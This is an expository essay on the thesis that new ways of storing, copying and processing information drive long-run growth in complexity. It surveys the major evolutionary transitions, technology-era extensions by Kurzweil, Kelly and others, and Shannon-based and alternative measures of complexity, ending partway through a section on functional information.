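# Information as the driver of long-run growth in complexity, from the first replicators to AI

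## What does it mean to say that information drives the growth of complexity?

Over about the past four billion years, some lines of descent on Earth have grown far more complex, leading from self-copying molecules to cells, then to animals with brains, and, in one kind of animal, to societies with libraries and computers. Several biologists, historians and technologists argue that complexity grows when a new way of storing, copying or processing information lets more information accumulate. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. Jablonka (2005), in *Evolution of information in major transitions*, described it as a book about information, mainly of the genetic kind.

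The step from RNA to DNA illustrates the idea. Both molecules are chains of units whose order can store information, and many biologists think that RNA carried genes first. *Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) gives indicative figures for both. Copying RNA introduces roughly one error in every 10,000 to one million units, while copying DNA introduces roughly one in every 100 million to 10 billion. RNA genomes, which survive today in viruses, reach about 30,000 units, while the DNA genomes of cells range from a million to 100 billion. More accurate copying goes with longer genomes, and a longer genome can specify a more complex body.

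### When the steps happened

| Step | What was new in the handling of information | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First replicators | Molecules that serve as patterns for their own copies | Unknown |
| Last universal common ancestor | A genome of some millions of units | About 4.2 billion years ago; secure traces of life begin near 3.5 billion |
| Eukaryotic cells | Genomes of once separate organisms at work in one cell | Between about 3.0 and 1.7 billion years ago |
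| Nervous systems | Fast processing, and learning within one lifetime | Probably shortly before 539 million years ago |
| Language | Ideas that pass from brain to brain | Capacity present by about 135,000 years ago |
| Writing | Storage outside brains | About 3300 to 3100 BC |
| Printing press in Europe | Cheap copying of long texts | About 1450 |
| Electronic computers | Processing outside brains | 1940s |

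The upper half of the table is much less certain than the lower. Nobody can date the first replicators, and Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, still called their origin an unsolved problem. Moody and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimated that the ancestor of all living things lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range from 4.33 to 4.09, and inferred that its genome encoded some 2,600 proteins, much like a modern bacterium's. They dated it with a molecular clock, which converts differences between genes into elapsed time and is calibrated with fossils and other traces in rock. *Assessing the earliest evidence for life in the geologic and genomic records* (2026), a review, calls this way of dating the ancestor "highly uncertain".

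Rocks give a later and firmer date. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, reports abundant signs of life from 3.5 billion years ago and only tenuous ones from 3.8 to 3.7 billion. Carbon in a 4.1-billion-year-old Australian crystal has a signature consistent with life, but processes in the crust or material from space could also have produced it. A find in India gives good support to the 3.5-billion-year date because the microbial traces and the datable crystals lie in the same rock, as ScienceAlert reported in *Scientists Find 3.5-Billion-Year-Old Evidence of Life* (2026). The clock's date is 700 million years earlier than the firm traces, a gap longer than the whole history of animals on recent estimates. Westall also notes a new date for the impact that formed the Moon, 4.36 billion years ago. If both that date and the clock are right,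 chemistry produced something about as complex as a bacterium within somewhere between 30 and 270 million years of the impact.

Eukaryotes, the cells with a nucleus that make up animals, plants and fungi, evolved over more than a billion years. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, dated the first steps to about 3.0 billion years ago. Mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and now supply the cell's energy, were acquired around 2.2 billion years ago, and the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes lived between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, dated the origin of animals to the early Ediacaran period, roughly 600 million years ago, which is more recent than previous molecular clock studies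 had estimated. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (October 2026), the first neural systems probably appeared late in the same period.

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, estimated the latest date by which humans had the capacity for language. They reasoned that the capacity must predate the first lasting split between human populations, because every living population has full language. The median of fifteen genetic estimates puts that split about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. We still don't know when people began to speak.

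Writing leaves objects behind. The earliest Mesopotamian tablets date from shortly before 3000 BC, and Getty's *Where Did Writing Come From?* connects them with accounting. Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026), in *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, argued that engraved marks from Ice Age Europe matched those tablets in statistical complexity. Koplenig (2026), in *Coding choices and short-sequence artifacts undermine claims of a conventional Paleolithic sign*, answered that the result depends on how one codes the marks, and that two-thirds of the sequences repeat a single sign. Because the status of the marks is disputed, the tablets are the safer starting point for now.

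### Bits, entropy and noisy copies

Claiming that information accumulates requires a unit to measure it, and that unit, the bit, comes from communications engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a message as a choice from a set of possible messages and measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. A bit is the information gained by singling out one of two equally likely possibilities. DNA has four bases, A, C, G and T. Identifying one of four equally likely bases takes two yes-or-no questions, so a base can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Moody and colleagues inferred that the last common ancestor's genome was at least 2.5 million bases long. A genome of 2.5 million bases could hold 5 million bits, a little over 600 kilobytes.

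Most sources use some symbols more than others, which makes the next symbol easier to guess and so less informative. Shannon's entropy allows for this. If each symbol has probability *p*, the average information per symbol is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

If the four bases occurred with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the entropy would be H = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per base, against the maximum of 2. Shannon made the same calculation for a four-letter alphabet and gave a code that averages 1.75 bits per letter, using 0 for the most common letter, then 10, 110 and 111 for the others. A source that can produce only one message has an entropy of zero, however long the message is.

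Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing, such as a copy, reduces uncertainty about another, such as its original. It equals the entropy of the original minus the uncertainty about the original that remains once one has the copy. Suppose the original is 1,000 binary digits, with 0 and 1 equally likely, so its entropy is 1,000 bits, and a copyist gets one digit in a hundred wrong. The reader does not know which digits are wrong, so the remaining uncertainty is −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) = 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits in all. The copy therefore carries 919 bits about the original, not 990, even though 990 digits are correct. If the copyist gets half the digits wrong, the mutual information is zero, because tossing a coin for each digit would match the original equally well.

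None of these quantities measures meaning or usefulness. Shannon treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and by his measure a random string of bases has the full 2 bits per base, while a working gene may have less. Solis, in *Big History*, quotes Shannon's warning that no single concept of information is likely to serve every application. Whether any measure could stand for complexity is a separate and harder problem.

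Confusing capacity with content causes more trouble in this literature than the formulas do. Capacity is how many bits a medium could hold or carry, and content is how many distinct or useful bits it does hold or carry. Suppose a publisher prints a thousand copies of a novel of 400,000 characters. At five bits a character, Shannon's figure for a teletype, one copy takes up 2 million bits and the whole print run 2 billion. The content is still one novel, which is 2 million bits at most and probably nearer 1 million, since Shannon estimated that the structure of English determines about half of what anyone writes. The other 999 copies add no content, but they bring the book more readers and protect it against fire, so copying can still matter a great deal to history.

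Gillings and colleagues estimate that all the DNA in all the cells on Earth has a storage capacity of about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes (5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs), compared with 5 × 10²¹ bytes for the world's digital storage in 2014. Both totals include many duplicates. Nearly every cell in a human body holds the same genome, and a popular video takes up space on every device that stores it.

### Replicators, heredity and selection

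Information of this kind can accumulate without a designer only if something copies it and some copies do better than others. A replicator is anything that passes its structure on to its copies, so that variants that leave more copies become more common. Genes are the standard example, and Gillings and colleagues extend the term to words and digital files, which people and machines copy. According to Szathmáry, evolution requires units that multiply, vary and pass on their characteristics, which is called heredity. Selection occurs when variants multiply at different rates. If two variants start in equal numbers and one leaves three copies a round while the other leaves two, the first outnumbers the second by about 58 to 1 after ten rounds, provided nothing else intervenes.

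Systems with heredity differ greatly in how many variants they can pass on. *The Big Picture* (Hillis, 1998), an essay by a computer designer, begins with oil drops that absorb nutrients, grow and split into smaller drops of roughly the same composition. These drops would have a kind of heredity, but perhaps only a handful of compositions could be passed on reliably. Szathmáry calls this limited heredity. In unlimited heredity, the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that will ever live. A chain of 100 DNA bases has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about 10⁶⁰, far more than the number of base pairs in the whole biosphere. Selection on DNA therefore never runs out of new variants, as selection on oil drops soon would.

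### Four claims under one thesis

The statement that information drives the growth of complexity combines four claims: that the steps in that growth can be described in terms of information, that information caused them, that they came faster and faster, and that this pattern will continue. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one without accepting the next.

Evolutionary biologists mostly claim that the growth of complexity can be described in terms of information. In an interview for the video archive Web of Stories, Maynard Smith said that what matters in evolution is the transmission of information "in a quite technical sense", and that the way it is stored and transmitted has occasionally changed. This is hard to dispute, since genes and languages plainly transmit something. It is also a modest claim, because events that can be described in the same vocabulary may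 have little else in common. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* (2025) objects that the major transitions are a mixed collection with different causes.

To say that information drives complexity is to claim that the complexity would not have arisen without new ways of handling information. Szathmáry writes only that the increase "may have been achieved" through the major evolutionary transitions. He also gives a rival explanation that needs no driver. Life cannot be simpler than some minimum, so if lineages start near that minimum and their complexity changes at random, average complexity will rise. A rising trend alone is therefore weak evidence that information caused the increase. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had already called the increase "neither universal nor inevitable" in their 1995 book, as quoted by Freethought Blogs,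 and they thought that bacteria were probably no more complex than they had been two billion years earlier.

Writers on big history, the study of the past from the Big Bang onwards, state the causal claim more boldly, though they usually pair information with another cause. Solis holds that flows of information are just as crucial as flows of energy, and that complexity needs both. The two are hard to separate in practice, as the eukaryotic cell shows. One school holds that the cell could not become complex until mitochondria supplied the energy. Kay and colleagues found that much of the cell's machinery, including the nucleus, evolved before mitochondria, which counts against that view. A reply from February 2026, *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that they infer a lot from one type of analysis. Even if Kay and colleagues are right, their finding weakens one explanation based on energy, and an explanation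 based on information would still need its own support.

Technologists argue that the growth of complexity has accelerated. Hillis gives the first steps a billion years, nervous systems a few hundred million, language less than a million and the latest steps a few decades, and concludes that the process is "feeding on itself". Gillings and colleagues tell a similar story, but in their chronology eukaryotes appeared a billion years after DNA, and animals with nervous systems took roughly another two billion, so the second wait was longer. With newer dates, the result depends on how eukaryotes are dated. If the count starts from the last common ancestor of all living things, 4.2 billion years ago, and eukaryotes are dated from the first steps in their evolution, the two waits are about 1.2 and 2.4 billion years, which is a slowdown. If eukaryotes are dated from the last common ancestor of living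 eukaryotes instead, the waits are about 2.5 and 1.1 billion years, which is an acceleration. The later steps, from language to computers, are closer together on any dating, but this may partly reflect which steps were chosen for the list.

The forecast is that a further transition is coming or has begun. Szathmáry's revised list of transitions ends at human societies with language. Hillis expects "something coming after us", and *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) asks whether humans are entering another transition now. Gillings and colleagues, two biologists and a communication scholar, make all four claims. They argue that biology and digital technology are already merging, and calculate that digital storage will rival the DNA of the biosphere in about 110 years if it keeps growing at 30 to 38 per cent a year. The 110-year figure assumes growth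 of 38 per cent; at 30 per cent it would take about 135 years. Both figures assume that the trend continues for more than a century, and they don't show how much of the storage would hold anything new.

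## Which transitions do the models list, and what do those transitions share?

Most lists of informational steps in the history of life go back to the eight transitions in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 book. A companion article, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith's *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995), states that these steps "involved changes in the way information is stored and transmitted". The book adds that in many transitions, units that could once reproduce alone could afterwards do so only as parts of a larger unit, as happened to the bacteria that became mitochondria. A step can have one of these features without the other, and most arguments about the list start with such steps.

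The table compares the 1995 list with Szathmáry's 2015 revision. The middle column draws on the revision and Jablonka and Lamb's *The evolution of information in the major transitions* (2006).

| Transition in the 1995 list | What changed in storage or transmission | In the 2015 list |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to groups in compartments | Molecules in one compartment pass to the next generation together | Kept, as the origin of protocells |
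| Separate genes to chromosomes | Linked genes copy in step and travel as a set | Merged into the origin of protocells |
| RNA as gene and enzyme to DNA genes and protein enzymes | DNA stores the sequence, and a code translates it into proteins | Kept, as the origin of the code and of prokaryotic cells |
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) to eukaryotes | Genomes of different origin work in one cell, and most DNA sits in a nucleus | Kept, and now includes sex |
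| Asexual clones to sexual populations | Each offspring combines genes from two parents | Dropped as a separate entry |
| Not listed | Some cells gain a further genome with plastids, the compartments that carry out photosynthesis | Added |
| Single cells to multicellular bodies | Dividing cells pass on which genes are active, as well as the genes | Kept |
| Solitary animals to colonies with non-breeding members | Signals and social learning coordinate the group | Kept |
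| Primate groups to human societies with language | Symbols and grammar carry ideas between people | Kept |

The first two steps change which molecules are passed on together. Separate genes in a protocell compete, and when the protocell divides, chance may leave one daughter without a gene it needs. Linking the genes in a chromosome removes much of the competition, because they replicate at the same time, and makes each daughter more likely to get a full set.

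With the genetic code, genes and enzymes became different molecules. An RNA molecule that serves as both is a compromise because, as Szathmáry explains, a larger alphabet of bases would let it catalyse more reactions but would also make copying less accurate. Proteins do not have to serve as templates for their own copies, so once cells could build them from a code, a far wider range of enzymes could evolve. Jablonka and Lamb split this step into two transitions, the move of heredity from RNA to DNA and the origin of the code. They lean towards the view that DNA came first, although most biologists assume the code did.

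An asexual parent passes on nearly all its genes, while a sexual parent has a one-half chance of passing any particular copy of a gene to any particular offspring. Sex also lets once-separate lineages exchange genes, so genetic information circulates within the whole population. The new feature of a multicellular body is that its cells pass on their pattern of gene activity along with their DNA. This is why liver cells produce more liver cells and skin cells produce more skin cells, even though both have the same DNA.

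In his 2015 revision, Szathmáry demoted sex because a mating pair, unlike a cell, never becomes part of a larger unit and does not produce other mating pairs as offspring. He also thought that sex arose together with the eukaryotic cell, though he left open whether the demotion would last. He promoted plastids because they came much later than mitochondria, when a well-established eukaryotic cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium. He also added a category, the limited transition, which has the usual features of a major transition but did not lead to a great spread of new forms. His example is the ciliates, single-celled organisms with one nucleus for running the cell and another for heredity.

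### Nervous systems and four kinds of inheritance

Neither list includes nervous systems. Jablonka and Lamb called this strange, since a transition was supposed to be marked by a change in how information is stored, transmitted and processed. They had made the same omission in their own earlier work. They explained that they had been following information from one individual to another, whereas nerve signals pass between the cells of a single animal.

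They no longer thought this was a good reason. Nerves carry signals faster and to more specific targets than hormones do, and even a few nerve cells can form an enormous number of circuits, some of which store memories. Nervous systems also let animals perceive each other's behaviour and learn from it. When such learning continues over generations, behaviour itself is inherited. Jablonka and Lamb argue that social groups and language, which are both on the list, depended on the earlier evolution of nervous systems, which is not on it.

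Szathmáry partly concedes the point in his revision. He describes nervous systems as "filial" transitions, meaning new evolving systems that arise inside an organism, and calls them a major outstanding issue. He puts the vertebrate adaptive immune system in the same class. This complicates the case for adding nervous systems to the list solely because they store information in a new way. The immune system also keeps a record of what the body has encountered, so by that standard it should be added too.

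Behind the objection lies a broader idea of heredity. Jablonka and Lamb distinguish four inheritance systems:

- Genetic inheritance passes on sequences of DNA.
- Epigenetic inheritance passes on differences between cells that do not depend on differences in DNA sequence. Chemical marks on DNA can keep a gene switched off through many cell divisions, and a cell membrane forms only in association with an existing membrane of the same kind.
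- Behavioural inheritance passes on what animals learn from each other, such as songs or places for courtship.
- Symbolic inheritance passes on ideas in language and other systems of symbols.

These four fit together only under a definition of information quite unlike Shannon's. For Jablonka and Lamb, a source carries information when a receiver can react to its form, and to variations in that form, in a functional way. A dark sky can therefore carry information for a bird, although nobody sent a message. This definition accounts for usefulness but doesn't measure information in bits.

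Jablonka and Lamb then put five yes-or-no questions to ten transitions, which are the original eight with the DNA step split in two and nervous systems added. No question gets a yes for all ten. Formerly independent units joined in six of them. Three clearly added a new type of hereditary information, and the first protocells possibly did. Transmission between generations changed in seven. Nine produced a new type of storage, and nine a new type of functioning whole. The exception on storage is the eukaryotic cell, even though the same paper says elsewhere that eukaryotes transformed how genetic information was stored. The answer apparently depends on how strictly one reads "new type". Language gets the same five answers as DNA, and nervous systems get the same five as the genetic code.

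### Schemes that continue into technology

Other writers have extended the series past language, and each had to choose a principle that would cover both cells and machines.

In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin defined a metasystem transition as the point at which several systems of one kind come under a new level of control. He traced these transitions from simple movement through reflexes and learning to human thought and culture. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Biological Evolution* applies the idea to the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, multicellular bodies and sex, and refers readers to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry for the details. Nervous systems fit Turchin's definition easily. Writing is harder to place because a clay tablet can store a lot of information without controlling anything by itself.

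Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, defined the six epochs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by where information resides. It resides in the structure of atoms in the first epoch, in DNA in the second, in patterns of brain activity in the third, and in the designs of hardware and software in the fourth. He forecast that human and machine intelligence would merge in the fifth epoch and that intelligence would spread through the universe in the sixth.

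The writer Kevin Kelly explicitly modelled his list on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's. The Technium's *Major Transitions in Technology* lists six steps: language, writing and mathematical notation, printing, science, industrial production, and universal communication, by which Kelly means a network that includes manufactured objects as well as people. He leaves out iron, steam power and electricity because he wants to track the organisation of knowledge, not important inventions. Industrial production does not fit that rule easily. Kelly argues that it belongs because scientific knowledge, once people applied it to craft, reorganised how things were made, but the same argument might justify including steam power.

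*Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) builds on Jablonka and Lamb's four systems to describe five levels of information: genomic, epigenomic, learned, inscribed in the surroundings, and "dark". Inscribed information includes scent marks and books. Dark information is output that complex algorithms produce and people cannot reproduce without a machine.

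Mario Alemi's *The Amazing Journey of Reason* (2020) describes a loop in which a system that processes information better obtains more energy, which it uses to store and process more information. Unlike many of the lists, this account states a cause. It also implies that an improvement in processing should bring in more energy than it uses, which could be checked.

| Scheme | What makes a new step | Steps after language | Where it fits badly |
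|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin | A new level of control | Culture | Storage that controls nothing by itself |
| Kurzweil | A new place where information resides | Technology, a merger of humans and machines, a universe filled with intelligence | Language and writing have no epoch of their own |
| The Technium | A new way of organising knowledge | Writing, printing, science, industry, universal communication | Industry, which mainly reorganises matter |
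| Robin and colleagues | A new kind of repository | Inscribed and dark information | Scent marks and libraries share a level |
| Alemi | Better processing that gains more energy | Connected human societies | The loop sets no boundary between steps |

The most ambitious scheme, in Glötzl's *Beyond Darwin*, divides the Earth's history into eight ages, each with its own medium: crystals, RNA, DNA, the nervous system, the cerebrum, external local data, the cloud and, in the future, quantum computers. He argues that technologies for storing, duplicating and processing information appear in that order within each age. The best example is the age of external local data, which brought writing, then the printing press, then electronic data processing. Glötzl criticises earlier chronologies, including Kurzweil's, for their subjective choice of milestones, and calls his own periods natural.

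The full sequence appears in only four of the seven ages up to the present. Crystals have only storage, RNA has no processing stage, and in the age of the cloud the internet supposedly makes duplication redundant. DNA has all three stages only because the classification is generous. Glötzl dates storage in DNA to 3.7 billion years ago and the matching duplication technology, cell division in which the cells stay attached, to 2.1 billion. But a genome that no cell could copy would have been lost when the first cell carrying it died, so storage and copying must have arrived together. Glötzl means the duplication of whole organisms, not of genes, but single cells had been dividing all along. He also dates a technology from when it became efficient and had far-reaching effects, not from its first appearance, which leaves him some freedom to choose dates that fit the sequence. Calling the sequence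 "natural" therefore seems too strong.

The same paper has a better idea, which Glötzl calls targeted variation. Most mutations change a genome at random, but gene transfer between bacteria, imitation, learning and teaching spread information that has already proved useful elsewhere. He argues that these mechanisms speed up evolution by shortening its detours. This causal claim does not depend on his eight ages. One could test it, for example, by comparing how quickly populations adapt with and without gene transfer.

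### Fusions and information leaps

The entries on the biologists' lists may not belong together. Robin and colleagues divide them into fusions and information leaps. In a fusion, such as the origin of eukaryotic cells or multicellular bodies, independently reproducing units combine. An information leap is a new form of storing or passing on information, such as the move to DNA or the origin of language. Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, recounts that the biologist David Queller noticed this split in 1997, when he wrote that the 1995 book was really two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation.

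Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson make the complaint most sharply in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution* (2011). They compare the list with the Great Chain of Being, the old idea that living things form a ladder with humans at the top. If the ladder reflects something real, they argue, biologists should be able to name the quantity that increases from rung to rung. They call what is missing "theoretical unity" and, in a passage that Herron quotes, describe the framework as "philosophically muddled and scientifically casual". Their argument bears directly on the informational thesis, since information is an obvious candidate for the quantity that increases. But the 1995 definition requires only a change in how information is stored and transmitted, not an increase in anything.

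One response is to keep only the fusions. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a transition. Units that could replicate independently before it must afterwards replicate only as part of the larger unit, and the group must have so little internal conflict that it behaves like a single organism. This excludes the genetic code, sex and language. Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the higher termites meet both conditions. *Melipona* bees fail the second because too much conflict remains in the colony, while social aphids have little conflict but fail the first because they can breed without their soldiers. Human societies meet neither condition. The definition also includes partnerships that the 1995 list omitted, such as the one between aphids and the *Buchnera* bacteria that live inside them.

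The narrower definition has already led to a useful generalisation. Obligate multicellularity, in which cells cannot live independently, has evolved only where daughter cells stay attached after division and so form a clone. Slime moulds, which build bodies from cells that crawl together, have evolved only part-time multicellularity. West and colleagues attribute this to kinship, since genetically identical cells have little to gain by cheating each other. Information plays little part in this explanation. Queller distinguished "fraternal" transitions, which join similar units such as the cells of one body, from "egalitarian" ones, which join unlike units such as the two ancestors of the eukaryotic cell. Kinship cannot explain egalitarian transitions because the partners are not relatives, so something else has to hold them together.

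Herron would also shorten the list. He compared eight versions, including his own. All eight include eukaryotic cells, multicellular bodies and insect-like societies. Three include language and two include the genetic code, while the comparison has no row for nervous systems. The agreement is less impressive because several of the eight set out to list only new individuals. Still, biologists most often leave off the steps that matter most to an informational account. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* likewise reports that the framework has shifted towards units nested inside larger units.

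Szathmáry defends the broad list. He calls the combination of two criteria "a feature rather than a bug" and points out that nobody claimed every transition had every feature. In his 2022 review *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha reconstructs the reasoning for combining the criteria. Fusions often cannot be completed without a change in how information passes between the parts. For example, cells in a body must transmit their specialised states when they divide, or no lasting division of labour can evolve, and an insect colony needs signals before it can function as a unit.

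Szathmáry argues that the genetic code was itself the product of a fusion. Suppose that two lineages of early cells had partly different codes, so that each could use some amino acids that the other could not. If genes moved between them and both translation systems ended up in one cell, each set of amino acids would be built into the cell's proteins, including the enzymes that operated the other system. After that, neither system could work alone. This scenario would make the code a transition on both criteria, but nobody has observed the events it describes. Szathmáry claims less for human societies. He agrees that a tribe is not like a beehive, but argues that language allows large groups of unrelated people to negotiate who does what, and that successful groups can spread their customs. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*,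 doubts that human groups have gone very far towards becoming individuals. One of his reasons is that when a higher-level individual forms, selection strips parts from the lower-level ones, and there is little sign of that in humans.

Okasha is not persuaded by the defence. He wants to drop the informational criterion because "the way in which information is transmitted" is too unclear, because fusions are more likely to form a natural kind (a class of events that really are alike), and because a general theory has a better chance if it covers only one sort of event. These are good reasons if the aim is a theory of how individuals form, but weaker ones if the aim is to explain the growth of complexity, since no fusion produced the brain. Robin and colleagues raise a similar worry from ecology. Single-celled eukaryotes count as a major transition, yet they remained a minor part of a mostly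 bacterial world for about a billion years. Photosynthesis changed the whole planet, yet it counts as neither a fusion nor an information leap.

Both sides are probably right about their own question. The transitions in which reproducing units fused form a reasonably coherent class, and the link between information and fusion seems real for multicellular bodies. But it does not unify the whole list, and it gives little support to the schemes that continue into technology, because printing and computing are not fusions of reproducing units.

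### When information would explain a transition

Almost any large change in life or society alters some flow of information, so a writer who already knows which events were important can usually describe each one in terms of information. To explain anything, a list of transitions needs a rule for inclusion that someone else could apply without knowing which events proved important. Two people should be able to use the rule to decide whether cases that nobody chose in advance, such as hormones, immune systems and photosynthesis, belong on the list, and they should reach the same answer. Jablonka and Lamb's trouble with storage in the eukaryotic cell shows how easily the criterion of a "new type" can fail that test.

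Under Szathmáry's rule, a population is on its way to a transition if independent units join, benefit from working together and have something new in their inheritance. But he adds that nobody can predict whether the transition will be major or only limited. Because "major" depends on later success, it is hard to identify a major transition while it is happening.

*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* offers a stricter rule by treating transitions as phase transitions, like water freezing. A transition takes place when two thermodynamic quantities, one for the lower-level units and one for the higher-level units, become equal. But the rule's precision is not enough to pick out the few events that matter, because the theory also counts each beneficial mutation that spreads through a population as a phase transition, on a much smaller scale.

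The list must also name the property that changed at each step and the direction of the change. For example, biologists can test the claim that DNA reduced copying errors and so allowed longer genomes, but they can derive no prediction from the claim that DNA stored information differently. Other steps would need other properties, such as the number of variants that can be inherited, the time a useful variant takes to spread, or the share of a record that survives a century. Different properties might matter at different steps, but then the steps would not have a single driver.

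The claim that information caused a transition can mean either that better handling of information was the advantage that made the change spread, or that it was a consequence that opened the way to greater complexity. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* points out that chromosomes may have evolved because of ordinary advantages, such as less conflict between genes and fewer daughter cells with genes missing. Only later did chromosomes make possible the gene networks on which complex organisms depend. Selection cannot favour a change because of what it will permit a billion years later. Anyone who makes this claim must therefore say which meaning they intend, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

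Finally, the claim needs cases that could count against it. Such cases exist because simpler forms live on beside the more complex ones after a transition, as *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* notes. Multicellular life offers the best comparison, since by Szathmáry's count it arose more than twenty times, with spectacular results only in plants, animals and fungi. Clonal growth cannot account for that difference, because many of the simpler lineages also grow as clones. Cells' ability to pass on specialised states might account for it. If this ability was already reliable in the ancestors of the three elaborate groups and poor in the others, information would explain a difference that kinship does not. If the simpler lineages had the ability just as early and just as reliably, it would not explain the difference.

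## Which measure of information could stand for complexity?

If information drives the growth of complexity, it should be possible to measure both and see whether they rise together. Shannon's entropy cannot measure complexity, because it is highest for random strings. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, but these differ greatly in which objects they count as complex.

Four examples show how the measures differ. The first is a random string of 1,024 DNA bases, the second is a string that repeats AC 512 times, and the third is a working gene of about the same length. The fourth is the genome of the common onion, which has about 16 billion bases, compared with about 3 billion in a human's. Much of the onion's extra DNA is repeated sequences, many left behind by stretches of DNA that copied themselves around the genome. A good measure should rank the gene above both strings, and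 it should not rank the onion far above the human merely because its genome is longer.

### Short descriptions and long calculations

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. An instruction to print AC 512 times needs only a few dozen bits in a suitable language. The random string has a capacity of 2,048 bits, and its shortest program is almost certainly about that long, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

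Kempes, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Assembly Theory and its Relationship with Computational Complexity*, explain why nobody can calculate this measure in general. No general method can prove that a program is the shortest one that produces a given string, and a string that looks random may have a pattern that everyone has missed. The choice of programming language also changes the answer, but switching between any two languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string. In practice people estimate the measure with compression software, which gives an upper limit.

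Such software can compress most genes only slightly, so a working gene scores slightly below a random string. The onion's repeats do compress, but the copies have mutated since they were made, and a program that reproduces the genome must list every difference. The onion's genome therefore probably still scores higher than the human one. Kolmogorov complexity fails as a measure of complexity in both comparisons.

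The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a remedy. Wolfram Science's *History [of complexity definitions]* describes it as the number of computational steps needed to reproduce something from its shortest description. Bennett's example was a table of the positions of the Moon and planets for a century. A short program can generate the table from the laws of motion, but it must run for a long time. A random string is shallow because its program just prints it, as is the AC string because its loop finishes quickly.

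Kempes and colleagues illustrate depth with two strings of 36 characters, one a jumble and the other the ten digits followed by the alphabet. They count one machine cycle for the jumble and 72 for the ordered string. Both strings are shallow by any reasonable count, and the comparison exaggerates the difference between them because it treats printing 36 arbitrary characters as a single step.

Depth suits the idea that complexity takes time to build up, and Bennett proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. But a gene may be shallow despite its long history. Genes compress poorly, which suggests that the shortest program for a gene more or less spells out its sequence, and if it does, the gene is shallow. Nobody knows whether this is so, because finding a gene's depth requires finding its shortest program first.

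Another approach is to measure order, which *On the statistical mechanics of life* (Jeffery, Pollack and Rovelli, 2019) defines as correlation, or the mutual information between the parts of a thing. Each end of a bar magnet can be north or south, but the two ends must differ, so knowing one end tells you the other and the magnet has 1 bit of order. The AC string is about as ordered as a string can be, so this measure has the opposite fault to Kolmogorov complexity. According to Wolfram Science, quite a few definitions of complexity from the 1980s were just Shannon's formula altered to give zero for both complete order and complete disorder. Such a formula gives a respectable score to anything in between, including a half-scrambled string that does nothing.

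Jeffery and colleagues also point out that, contrary to a common belief, physical entropy need not fall as order grows. When oil separates from water, both increase. A reviewer of *The calculation of information and organismal complexity* raised a similar objection to its premise that complexity increases through a reduction in entropy. The reviewer argued that as a set of reacting molecules grows more complex, it gains more ways to dissipate energy, and total entropy goes up.

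### Measures that depend on what a sequence does

None of the measures so far takes account of whether a sequence is any use. The physicist Christoph Adami's physical complexity does so by asking how much a sequence reveals about the environment in which it evolved. One compares the same stretch of DNA across a population. Where only one base works, selection leaves every individual with that base. Where any base will do, mutation eventually makes all four equally common. If Hᵢ is the entropy at position *i*, physical complexity is

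C = Σ (2 − Hᵢ) bits.

Suppose a gene has 1,024 positions. At 500 of them, every member of the population has the same base, which gives 2 bits each. At another 300, two bases are equally common, which gives 1 bit each. The remaining 224 are free to vary and give 0 bits. The total is 1,300 bits out of a possible 2,048. A random string or a run of ACs scores zero if it isn't under selection and mutation has had time to scramble it. The same is true of the onion's extra DNA, to the extent that its sequence makes no difference to the plant.

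The formula can overestimate the information in a young population, because individuals with a recent common ancestor share bases even where selection has had no effect. One can correct for this by comparing the population with what neutral evolution (mutation and chance without selection) would have produced. The formula also treats positions separately, so it misses information in combinations of bases that only work together.

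*Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* reports the view of Adami and colleagues that selection forces genomes to behave like Maxwell's demon, the imaginary being that creates order by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Selection keeps mutations that fit the environment and discards the rest, so genomic complexity rises. The argument works best while the environment stays the same. If fish move into a dark cave, their genes for eyes stop being information about where they live, even though the DNA sequence has not changed.

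Functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003, starts from a chosen task. One sets a level of performance and finds the fraction F of all possible configurations that reach it. Then

I = −log₂ F.

Functional information is zero if every configuration can do the task, and log₂ N bits if only one in N can. Each halving of the fraction of configurations that can do the task adds one bit. If none can, functional information is undefined.

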